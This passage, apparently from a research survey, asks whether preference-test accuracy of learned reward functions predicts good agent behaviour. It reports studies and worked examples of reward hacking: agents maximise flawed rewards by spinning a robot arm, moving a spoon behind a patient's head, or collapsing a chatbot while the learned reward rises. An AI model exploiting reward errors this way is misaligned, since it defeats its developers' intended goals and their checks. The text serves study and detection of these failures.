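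The comparisons rule out less if we already know that the weights aren't negative. If the weights also add up to 1, the first answer rules out only efficiency weights above 0.727, which is 27% of the range from 0 to 1. The second rules out those below 0.5. Every efficiency weight between 0.5 and 0.727 scores 100% on both pairs. The table shows three sets of weights from that interval.

| Weights | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Order, best first |
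|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the driver's own | −5.60 | −5.40 | −5.90 | 2, 1, 3 |
| (2.5, 1) | −6.50 | −6.45 | −7.20 | 2, 1, 3 |
| (1.2, 1) | −4.16 | −3.72 | −3.82 | 2, 3, 1 |

All three rank route 2 above the other two routes, but the last set puts route 3 above route 1, and the driver would disagree. The two test pairs don't reveal this because neither compares route 1 with route 3.

More comparisons narrow the range, but only if their switch points fall inside it. A pair in which one route is both faster and greener has no switch point, so it doesn't narrow the range.

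The angle formula from the previous section shows how much a perfect score on random pairs narrows the weights. It gives an error rate of $\theta/\pi$, where the angle $\theta$ allows for the correlation between the objectives, so wrong weights pass a test of $n$ independent pairs with probability $(1-\theta/\pi)^n$. Setting this to 5% turns the bound on the error rate into a bound on the angle. For a driver whose true weight on efficiency is 0.667, and two objectives with equal variance, these weights would each have at least a 5% chance of a perfect score:

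| Perfect score on | Uncorrelated objectives | Correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.38 to 0.96 |
| 1,000 pairs | 0.66 to 0.67 | 0.64 to 0.70 |

When fuel use and travel time are strongly correlated, a reward function can correctly predict a driver's preferences in all 100 pairs of trajectories whether the driver cares more about fuel than time or hardly cares about fuel at all.

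### When a finite test proves alignment

The weights don't have to be exactly right if every remaining set leads to the same behaviour. In the example, all the weights in the wedge make route 2 the best of the three. If there are no other routes, the two comparisons prove that an agent that maximises the learned reward will choose the route the driver would.

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) develop this idea into a kind of driving test for agents. They call an agent aligned in an environment if its behaviour is optimal under the tester's reward function. In the approximate version, the agent's return from any state may be at most $\epsilon$ below the best possible.

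Their proof that a short test can establish exact alignment needs several conditions. The agent must be rational, meaning that it only takes actions that are best under its own reward. Its reward and the tester's must both be weighted sums of the same known features. The tester must also know their own reward, and know the environment well enough to work out the best actions in every state. The test then works as follows:

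1. For each state, the tester takes a best action and an inferior one, and calculates the expected feature totals that follow from each if the agent behaves optimally afterwards.
2. Subtracting the second list from the first gives a vector $d$. Under the tester's own weights $w$, $w \cdot d$ is positive.
3. The agent passes if its weights $w'$ also give $w' \cdot d > 0$ for every such vector.

If the agent passes, every action that is inferior for the tester is also strictly inferior for the agent, so a rational agent never takes it. Many of the inequalities follow from others, so the tester can drop them.

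The inequality must be strict. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies $w' \cdot d \ge 0$ and is consistent with any behaviour, including the tester's ideal, but an agent with that reward is indifferent between all actions and might do anything. Similarly, an agent whose reward ties a good action with a bad one might take the bad one.

A tester who can't see the agent's weights can calculate them by asking for the reward in at most $k$ suitable states, where $k$ is the number of features. The tester can also ask the agent which of two trajectories it prefers. The answers prove alignment if every set of weights that fits them would pass the test above, as in the example with three routes. In a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without entering water, Brown and colleagues needed only two of these questions. One checks that the agent would rather reach the goal than keep walking,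 and the other that it would rather walk on land than enter water.

Random comparisons quickly rule out weights far from the true ones, but weights close to them remain possible after most comparisons. With two objectives and evenly spread switch points, the range of possible weights shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Shrinking it faster requires questions chosen to split the remaining range. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier result that random comparisons shrink the set of possible weights exponentially, so that a logarithmic number would be enough, but this seems too optimistic.

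### What fails without those conditions

Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment if the tester can only watch what the agent does and can't assume that it is rational. An agent that picks a wrong action 1% of the time in some state has a 37% chance of looking perfect in 100 observations of that state. More observations reduce this chance, but never to zero.

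Asking an agent for its preferences avoids this problem only if the agent acts on the same reward that produces its answers. The two rewards can differ in a network like the one in *Event2Reward*, whose comparisons and progress predictions came from different outputs.

The condition about shared features is probably the hardest to meet. Suppose an agent's reward also depends on road noise, but the tester's features don't include noise and the test routes are all equally loud. The agent can pass the test and later take a long detour to avoid a noisy street. Brown and colleagues reply that the features can be complex and a neural network can learn them. They also cite methods that let a robot detect when its features can't explain a person's input. But if a network can change its reward for any situation separately, a finite set of comparisons can't prove alignment, because changing the reward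 in a situation that no test trajectory visits would leave every answer the same.

People usually can't write down their own reward function, so Brown and colleagues propose building an approximate test from a person's preferences. They tried this in a driving simulator, first with a program in place of the person. The best tests correctly classified every reward function in a sample as aligned or misaligned, and one of them needed only six questions, selected from 100 collected preferences. In a pilot study with human labels, accuracy was 72%. The pilot was only a first attempt, but the gap suggests that the guarantees depend heavily on noise-free answers.

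A test for one environment also doesn't cover others. A new road could add a fourth route on which the remaining weights disagree. However, Brown and colleagues prove that if a tester can build artificial environments and see everything a rational agent would do in them, two such environments are enough to establish approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and true reward.

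In each state, the agent can either stay or accept a gamble between the states that the tester considers best and worst. The tester rescales their own reward so that the worst state has 0 and the best has 1. If a state's rescaled reward is 0.6, an aligned agent should stay there when the gamble's chance of reaching the best state is slightly below 0.6, and gamble when it is slightly above. One environment uses the lower chance for every state, and the other uses the higher one. An agent that chooses correctly in every state of both environments must have nearly the same rescaled reward as the tester in each state.

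The "two questions" in this test are therefore large, since the answer to each consists of the agent's decision in every state. The required precision can also be high. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return on this scale is 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the two rewards must agree to within 0.005 in every state.

### Agreement on segments of every length

Mu and colleagues prove that if a learned reward ranks all segments as the labeller does, for every segment length and under any given weights, then the policy that maximises the learned reward is the one the labeller would consider best. The theorem doesn't require a linear reward.

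The theorem assumes that the learned reward agrees with human preferences, which is what a test is supposed to establish. This assumption covers infinitely many comparisons, whereas a test might contain 1,000 pairs of 50-step segments. Brown and colleagues start from a finite number of answers and need strong conditions on the reward to draw a conclusion about behaviour. Mu and colleagues avoid those conditions by assuming that the learned reward is never wrong.

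Their proof also has a gap when outcomes are uncertain. It moves from the ranking of individual segments to the ranking of policies by their average return, on the grounds that segments can be arbitrarily long. But a reward can rank single outcomes correctly and still misrank their averages, as the weak crash penalty did in the earlier driving example. Suppose an episode can end in three ways:

| | Good outcome | Middling outcome | Bad outcome | 60% good, 40% bad | Always middling |
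|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Learned return | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The learned reward ranks all three outcomes correctly, so its preference accuracy is 100%. The gamble has the higher average true reward, but an agent trained on the learned reward would always choose the middling outcome.

Longer segments can sometimes reveal the error. If the agent can reach several outcomes in one run, the labeller can compare a segment containing two middling outcomes with one containing a good and a bad outcome. Both segments have a true total of 1.0, but their learned totals are 1.8 and 1.0. A reward function that matched the labeller's preferences on segments of every length could not contain this error. But if the episode ends after one outcome, no segment contains two outcomes to compare in this way. The theorem holds when each policy produces the same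 trajectory every time, because comparing two policies is then the same as comparing two trajectories.

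## Whether accurate rewards produce good behaviour

Preference tests use trajectories that have already been collected. An agent in training produces new ones, and training makes those with a high learned return more common. If the learned reward overrates a bad behaviour, the agent tends to learn that behaviour, even if it was rare in the test.

### How optimisation finds errors

Suppose 1% of trajectories are bad, and a learned reward scores them above all the others but makes no other mistakes. On random pairs, it is wrong only when exactly one of the two trajectories is bad. This happens in 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of pairs, so the accuracy is about 98%.

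The simplest way to optimise a reward is best-of-N selection, which samples N trajectories and keeps the one with the highest learned return. A single bad trajectory is enough to spoil the result if its learned return is the highest.

| Trajectories sampled | Chance that the selected one is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

Reinforcement learning can search harder than this. It changes the policy repeatedly, so trajectories that the first policy would almost never produce can become common.

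Errors among poor trajectories can be harmless. Suppose another reward ranks the best 10% of trajectories perfectly and puts them above the rest, but ranks the remaining 90% in reverse order. It misranks every pair drawn from the bottom 90%, and these make up 81% of random pairs, so its accuracy is only 19%. Yet choosing the highest-reward trajectory from 100 random ones gives the best of them unless all 100 come from the bottom 90%, which happens about once in 38,000 attempts. The errors would matter for an agent that couldn't yet produce anything in the top 10%, because the reward would push it towards its worst behaviour.

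Errors can also be spread evenly over all trajectories. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse a learned return that equals the true return plus independent noise, both normally distributed. They calculate the effect of optimisation numerically, but the angle formula from the section on weights gives it exactly. The correlation $\rho$ between the learned and true returns is

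$$\rho = \cos\big(\pi(1-\text{accuracy})\big)$$

If we select trajectories by learned return, $\rho$ is also the ratio of the resulting improvement in true return to the improvement we would get by selecting on true return itself.

| Accuracy | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 98% | 99.8% |

With this kind of noise, selecting from more trajectories never makes the expected result worse, and even 80% accuracy is quite useful. With the errors in the first example, using a 98% accurate reward to choose from 100 trajectories usually yields a bad one. We can't tell from accuracy alone which kind of error a reward has. Wen and colleagues saw both patterns when they tested rewards for language models. In one set of tests, the true score hardly ever fell as selection became stronger. In another, it fell for nearly every learned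 reward, including some about as accurate as those in the first set.

### Similar accuracy, very different policies

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the Firefighters task, with its two objectives of professionalism and proximity. They simulated 15 users with five different weight settings. Each user supplied 200 trajectories, of which 80% were close to the best behaviour for that user's weights and the rest were random. Half of the labelled pairs went into training and half into the test. (They split the data by pair, so some trajectories probably appear in both halves.)

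The study compares three ways of learning the rewards and weights. SVSL uses only the fixed collection of comparisons, then trains an agent on the result. PbMORL, the method of Mu and colleagues, learns from comparisons of trajectories that its own agent produces during training. SVSL-P, the new method, starts from the fixed collection and then adds comparisons of its own agent's behaviour.

One of the two measures of the resulting policies is hypervolume. With two objectives, a policy's true returns are a point on a plane, which covers the rectangle between itself and a reference point, here (0, 0). The hypervolume is the total area covered by all the policies' rectangles, counting overlaps once. For example, policies with returns of (4, 1) and (2, 3) have a hypervolume of 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. A policy with a negative return on either objective adds nothing.

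The maximum utility loss measures how badly the policies can serve a user. It is the largest difference, at any weight setting, between the best weighted return that any policy can achieve and the best among the learned policies. If the best achievable policies had returns of (5, 1) and (2, 4), the two policies above would lose 0.5 at equal weights and 1 with all the weight on either objective, so their maximum utility loss would be 1.

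| Method | Held-out accuracy | Hypervolume | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVSL | 91.5% | 0 | 45.1 |
| PbMORL | 92.2% | 35.4 | 0.67 |
| SVSL-P | 96.8% | 39.0 | 0.12 |
| Training on the true reward | | 40.5 | 0 |

These are averages over ten runs. SVSL and PbMORL differ by 0.7 points in accuracy, less than the standard deviation across SVSL's runs (2.2 points), but one produced useless policies and the other fairly good ones.

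The utility loss of 45 shows that, for at least one weight setting, the agent spent most of the episode losing points. The best trajectories in this task take about ten steps, and no step earns more than 1, so the best possible return is roughly 10 at most. A loss of 45 therefore implies a return of about −35 or lower; the worst possible return over 50 steps is −50. The hypervolume of 0 doesn't show this by itself, since a policy that just misses a positive return on one objective also covers no area.

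Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that the learned rewards didn't generalise to the situations the agent met. A reward can fit comparisons from a fixed collection without giving its highest return to the behaviour that users want. SVSL-P therefore pauses every 500 steps and selects 300 pairs of trajectories from the agent's experience, using the method of Hu and colleagues. Eleven of the users then judge which trajectory is better overall and which is better on each objective. If the agent has found a bad behaviour with a high learned return, that behaviour can appear in these pairs, and the users' answers then lower its reward.

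This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of asking about the agent's own behaviour, because SVSL-P and PbMORL also received far more labels. The fixed collection had only about 100 training pairs per user for each question, while the settings in the paper imply more than a million further judgements for each of these two methods. But PbMORL's extra labels barely improved its accuracy on the held-out pairs, so the accuracy test missed most of whatever made its policies so much better than SVSL's.

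The second task was a simulated car with three objectives: reaching its destination, safety and comfort. SVSL had the lowest accuracy (77.1%) and by far the worst policies, with a maximum utility loss of 14.8. Accuracy didn't predict which of the other two methods would produce better policies. SVSL-P was more accurate than PbMORL overall (90.8% against 89.0%) and 13 points more accurate on safety alone, but its loss was slightly higher (1.15 against 1.10).

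### Rewards that rely on misleading features

A learned reward can rank the test trajectories correctly for the wrong reasons. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated robot arms that had to reach a target, feed a patient or scratch an itch. They made trajectories by adding different amounts of random action to an expert's behaviour, and a scripted labeller compared them.

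The largest training set had 52,326 pairs, which is exactly the number that 324 trajectories can form, so the data were probably less varied than you would expect from the total. The test used all 1,770 pairs from another 60 trajectories. The researchers then trained agents for a million steps on either the learned or the true reward, with three runs of each.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
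|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor training of the agents can't explain these failures, because in all three tasks the learned reward gave a higher return to the failing agent than to the agent trained on the true reward. On the reaching task, the failing agent's return was 45.0 and the other agent's was 3.4.

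In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front. The learned reward favoured a smaller signed distance, when it should have favoured a smaller absolute distance. If the score is minus the distance, a spoon 5 cm in front of the mouth scores −5 under either measure. A spoon 5 cm behind the mouth should also score −5, but it scores +5 when the distance is signed. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Few test trajectories went behind the mouth, so the mistake hardly affected accuracy.

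The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Arm speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data, so the learned reward gave it a small positive weight. At speeds far above those in the data, even a small weight produced a large reward.

Removing inputs unrelated to the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. It didn't help with feeding, where the learned reward depended in the wrong way on an input that did matter. Hiding relevant information made performance worse. In one feeding experiment, success fell from 97% to 4% when information about the food was hidden from the reward function, although an agent trained on the true reward with the same information hidden succeeded 99% of the time.

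Tien and colleagues found that noisy training labels could make agents perform far worse without lowering the reward's test accuracy. With two of the four types of noise they tried, accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels. Some rewards with a validation accuracy of 99.5% also led to worse behaviour than rewards that were trained on less data and had an accuracy of 98.5%.

These results are from 2022, but the societies study found a similar failure in 2026. *Event2Reward* also found that training on preferences gave nearly perfect comparisons without improving learning, although its agents received their reward from a different output. Tien and colleagues suggested collecting comparisons repeatedly as the agent learns, and the Firefighters results support this.

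### Training a new agent on the finished reward

When researchers collect comparisons during training, the agent and its reward change together. The agent may behave well because of the whole sequence of rewards it trained on, even though training another agent on the final reward alone wouldn't produce the same behaviour. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this by freezing the final reward and training new agents on it from scratch.

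Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied the first agent's training from one million to eight million steps but kept the number of comparisons fixed. At each setting they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each. Training the first agent for longer improved its performance but made the new agents perform worse.

The researchers think the cause was the mix of behaviour in the comparisons. With eight million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, while with one million they covered a wide range of quality. A new agent starts by moving almost at random, and a reward fitted mostly to good running may guide it badly. The same problem could have contributed to SVSL's failure in the Firefighters task, since 80% of the trajectories in its collection were close to the best possible. However, McKinney and colleagues found no significant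 effect of this kind in their smaller grid tasks.

One of those tasks had two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first. Each network can give a falsely high reward to places the first agent rarely visited. The average varies less there, so the false rewards are less likely to attract a new agent. Averaging barely changed the first agent's performance, so testing that agent alone would not have shown the benefit.

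McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that someone who needs only one agent in one environment can keep the first agent and discard the reward. The frozen reward matters for training a different kind of agent later or for use in a new environment. The good Firefighters results for PbMORL and SVSL-P come from agents that trained alongside their rewards, so they don't show whether the final rewards could train new agents.

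This is another reason to doubt that a reward should be fitted only to the agent's recent behaviour, since such a reward may guide an untrained agent poorly. Keeping a broad sample of earlier behaviour in the training data seems safer.

### When comparison error limits the loss

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true return of a policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its average learned return. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best under the learned reward. Since $\hat J(\hat\pi)$ is at least as high as $\hat J(\pi^*)$,

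$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the learned reward underrates the best policy plus the amount by which it overrates the policy it selects. Errors on other policies do not affect this bound, so a learned reward can misrank poor trajectories without doing harm.

A test measures the learned reward's error on the test trajectories, which may differ greatly from those that $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ produce. If neither policy produces any trajectory more than $C$ times as often as the test distribution does, the learned reward's mean absolute error on either policy's trajectories is at most $C$ times its mean absolute error on the test trajectories.

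In the first example, suppose ordinary trajectories have a true and learned return of 1, and bad ones have a true return of 0 and a learned return of 2. Bad trajectories make up 1% of the test distribution, so the average error there is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. An agent that produces only bad trajectories has an average error of 2, which is 100 times as large because it produces them 100 times as often. If the test distribution contained no bad trajectories, $C$ would be infinite and the test would give no bound.

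Best-of-N selection can make a trajectory at most $N$ times as likely as it was under the initial policy. Reinforcement learning has no such limit unless researchers restrict how far the policy can move from its starting point. Accuracy on the initial policy's trajectories should therefore predict the results of best-of-N selection better than those of reinforcement learning.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study learning from a fixed collection of comparisons. They prove that if the data cover a target policy, the number of comparisons needed to match that policy grows only polynomially, and that some coverage of this kind is necessary.

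Their algorithm considers a set of rewards that fit the data nearly as well as the fitted reward, and picks a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them. An unfamiliar behaviour with a high return under one of these rewards will often have a low return under another. Because the algorithm is cautious in this way, the data need to cover only the target policy, not every policy that a faulty reward might favour. The guarantee doesn't apply to an agent that simply maximises the fitted reward.

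Choosing which trajectories to compare can also provide coverage. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses a method that learns a simulator from recorded data and asks for comparisons of simulated, near-optimal trajectories. The paper splits the loss into one part due to errors in the simulator and another due to errors in the reward. Comparing near-optimal trajectories removes the coverage factor from the reward part, which then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many. The simulator part keeps its own coverage factor, and more comparisons can't make up for an inaccurate simulator.

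Low error on comparisons therefore limits the loss only under fairly demanding conditions. These arguments also depend on how far the learned returns or probabilities are from the true ones, which accuracy does not measure. The reward with the weak crash penalty ranked all the individual outcomes correctly but still gave a dangerous gamble the higher expected return.

### Reward models for chatbots

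Developers who train chatbots with these methods usually call the learned reward a reward model. Many reward models are available, so researchers can check whether the more accurate ones also produce better chatbots.

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same language model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gives 90 pairs. They then measured how much of the improvement available from the "true" reward they got by using each copy instead.

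The Spearman correlation between reward model accuracy and results was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they match. More accurate reward models therefore tended to produce better results, but models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different ones.

The choice of test pairs affected these correlations. Accuracy on pairs of a very good and a middling response best predicted results for PPO, while accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response was a better predictor for best-of-N selection. This makes sense if PPO pushes the chatbot further than best-of-N does, into a range where only good responses remain to be compared. Testing on responses from the chatbot being trained didn't consistently help, but those responses were generated before its training, so they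 couldn't show what it would learn to exploit.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (*RewardBench 2*, 2025) ran a larger study with more varied reward models. In most of their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on several tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on these tasks.

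They also trained a chatbot by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Benchmark scores roughly identified the weakest reward models, but among reward models that suited the chatbot, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good chatbots. Results were much worse if the reward model and the chatbot started from different versions of the same language model, or if the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts. For this reason, some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the chatbot.

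Malik and colleagues conclude that good benchmark scores are necessary but not sufficient for good training results. Their method may understate the differences between reward models, because they report the best version of each chatbot saved during training. A chatbot that improved and then collapsed would still get a good score.

*R-Align* (2026) reports a collapse of this kind. It used two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks to train copies of the same chatbot. The learned reward rose steadily for both copies. One kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction tasks, while the other's average score collapsed. A rising learned reward therefore does not guarantee progress, though a comparison of only two reward models can't establish how common such collapses are.

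In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter model kept their length much more stable and gave better results. Scores on the original RewardBench tended to rise with reward model quality, but a higher-scoring model didn't always produce a better chatbot.

A test can predict training results better if it measures what the chatbot is supposed to learn. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers that are both of high general quality, but only one meets a particular user's needs. The researchers report that a reward model's accuracy on these pairs predicts the results of best-of-N selection and PPO better than its accuracy on earlier benchmarks. Part of this advantage may come from using the same kind of personal criteria to build the test and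 judge the chatbots.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which reward errors matter during training. They study policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. In their simplest model, each update changes a response's score in the policy in proportion to

$$\text{probability} \times (\text{reward} - \text{average reward})$$

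A response can therefore gain ground quickly because it is already common, even if a better one exists.

Suppose a chatbot gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre answer 20% of the time and a bad answer the rest of the time. The true rewards for these answers are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average reward is −0.62. The table shows how training pushes the probability of each of the two better answers, first with the true reward and then with a reward that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1.

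| Answer | Push with the true reward | Push with the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 | 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 | 0.20 × (−0.02) = −0.004 |

With the true reward, the mediocre answer gets a push more than 17 times as large as the best answer gets, and soon crowds it out. The policy then changes very slowly because the average reward is already close to 0.8. The wrong reward avoids this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a single prompt, unrelated responses and exact updates.

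They saw a similar effect with a real language model that had to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, whereas rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both. Half credit ranks partly correct answers above wrong ones, as most people would, but a reward that treated both as equally bad sometimes trained the model better.

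Errors can do harm when they give a bad response a high reward, as in the first example. A moderate reward can also do harm if the bad response is common, because the policy can get stuck on it. Errors tend to be harmless when the response's learned reward is below the policy's initial average, unless that response is actually the best one, because training usually makes such responses less common.

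Errors on very rare responses can also be harmless if the search stops earlier than in the first example. In the theorem, the share of responses that can have wrong rewards without much effect shrinks exponentially with training time. For one unit of training time and typical values of the other constants, the theorem guarantees a policy change below 1% only if errors of size 2 affect fewer than about one response in two million. An error that affects 1% of responses is far too common for this guarantee.

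Shang and colleagues used these ideas to adjust accuracy. Their harm-aware version does not penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected response scores below the chatbot's average learned reward. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and treated another reward model as the ground truth. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy. However, every version had a correlation below 0.4 with the improvement from training, and some correlations were negative.

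This is weaker than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO. Their ten reward models differed only in the number of reversed labels, while Shang and colleagues chose a more diverse set. Accuracy may be more useful for comparing versions of one reward model than for comparing models built differently, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

### Accuracy as a cheap screen and the checks to add

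Accuracy is worth measuring partly because scoring a thousand labelled pairs takes very little computation, while each result from Tien and colleagues required a million steps of training. Measuring accuracy also identifies many bad rewards. The least accurate method in the car task produced by far the worst policies, and the weakest reward models in RewardBench 2 generally produced weaker chatbots. For best-of-N selection, accuracy on a suitable test can by itself be a good guide to performance.

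Accuracy becomes unreliable when researchers use it to choose among rewards that have already passed this screen. SVSL and PbMORL looked equally good at about 92%, and the top model on a benchmark may not suit the chatbot. A reward that scores 60% when 90% is possible probably needs more work, but one that scores 95% still needs other checks.

One quick check is to look at the trajectories with the highest learned returns. In the first example, nearly all of the top 20 out of 2,000 trajectories would be bad, and a person could see this in a few minutes. A reward with the same fault would get a perfect score on 20 random pairs about two times in three. McKinney and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which accuracy fell as the reward model's own scores rose, which is another reason to look at the top of the range. However, this check can't reveal behaviour that no agent has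 produced yet, such as the spinning arm.

Some reward models write out reasons before choosing a response, and researchers can check those too. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared such reasons with those of human experts. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of no more than 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right response, but o3 checked the length, while o3-mini relied on a heading that described the advertisements as short. Across the paper's benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' only about half as often as o3's did.

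Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model to give both the right answer and the right reasons. A chatbot trained with it did 7% better on creative writing than the comparison. This supports training on reasons, but is only indirect evidence that checking a reward model's reasons can predict which existing model will work best. The check also can't be used on a reward function that only outputs numbers.

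During training, researchers should track performance with a measure that the agent isn't trained on. The *R-Align* collapse was visible in the task scores but not in the learned reward, and response length would have been a warning sign in *Nemotron-Cascade*. New comparisons of the agent's own behaviour serve a similar purpose and can also be used to correct the reward. The Firefighters results and the earlier experiments by Hu and colleagues support collecting these comparisons.

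If the reward will be used again, the most direct test is to freeze it and train several new agents. This takes a lot of computation, but one agent isn't enough, because McKinney and colleagues found large differences between new agents in their two-room task. Distances between reward functions, such as EPIC, also need care because they can depend on the data used to compute them. Tien and colleagues found that rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels when EPIC was computed on the training data, but further away when it was computed on steps from the trained agents.

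Researchers can also add pairs to the preference test that compare the trained agent's behaviour with known good behaviour. In the study by Tien and colleagues, each of the three learned rewards scored the failing agent trained on it higher than a successful agent. Showing a labeller a clip of the spinning arm next to a clip of a successful reach would have revealed the flaw in a reward that ranked 96.6% of the 1,770 test pairs correctly.
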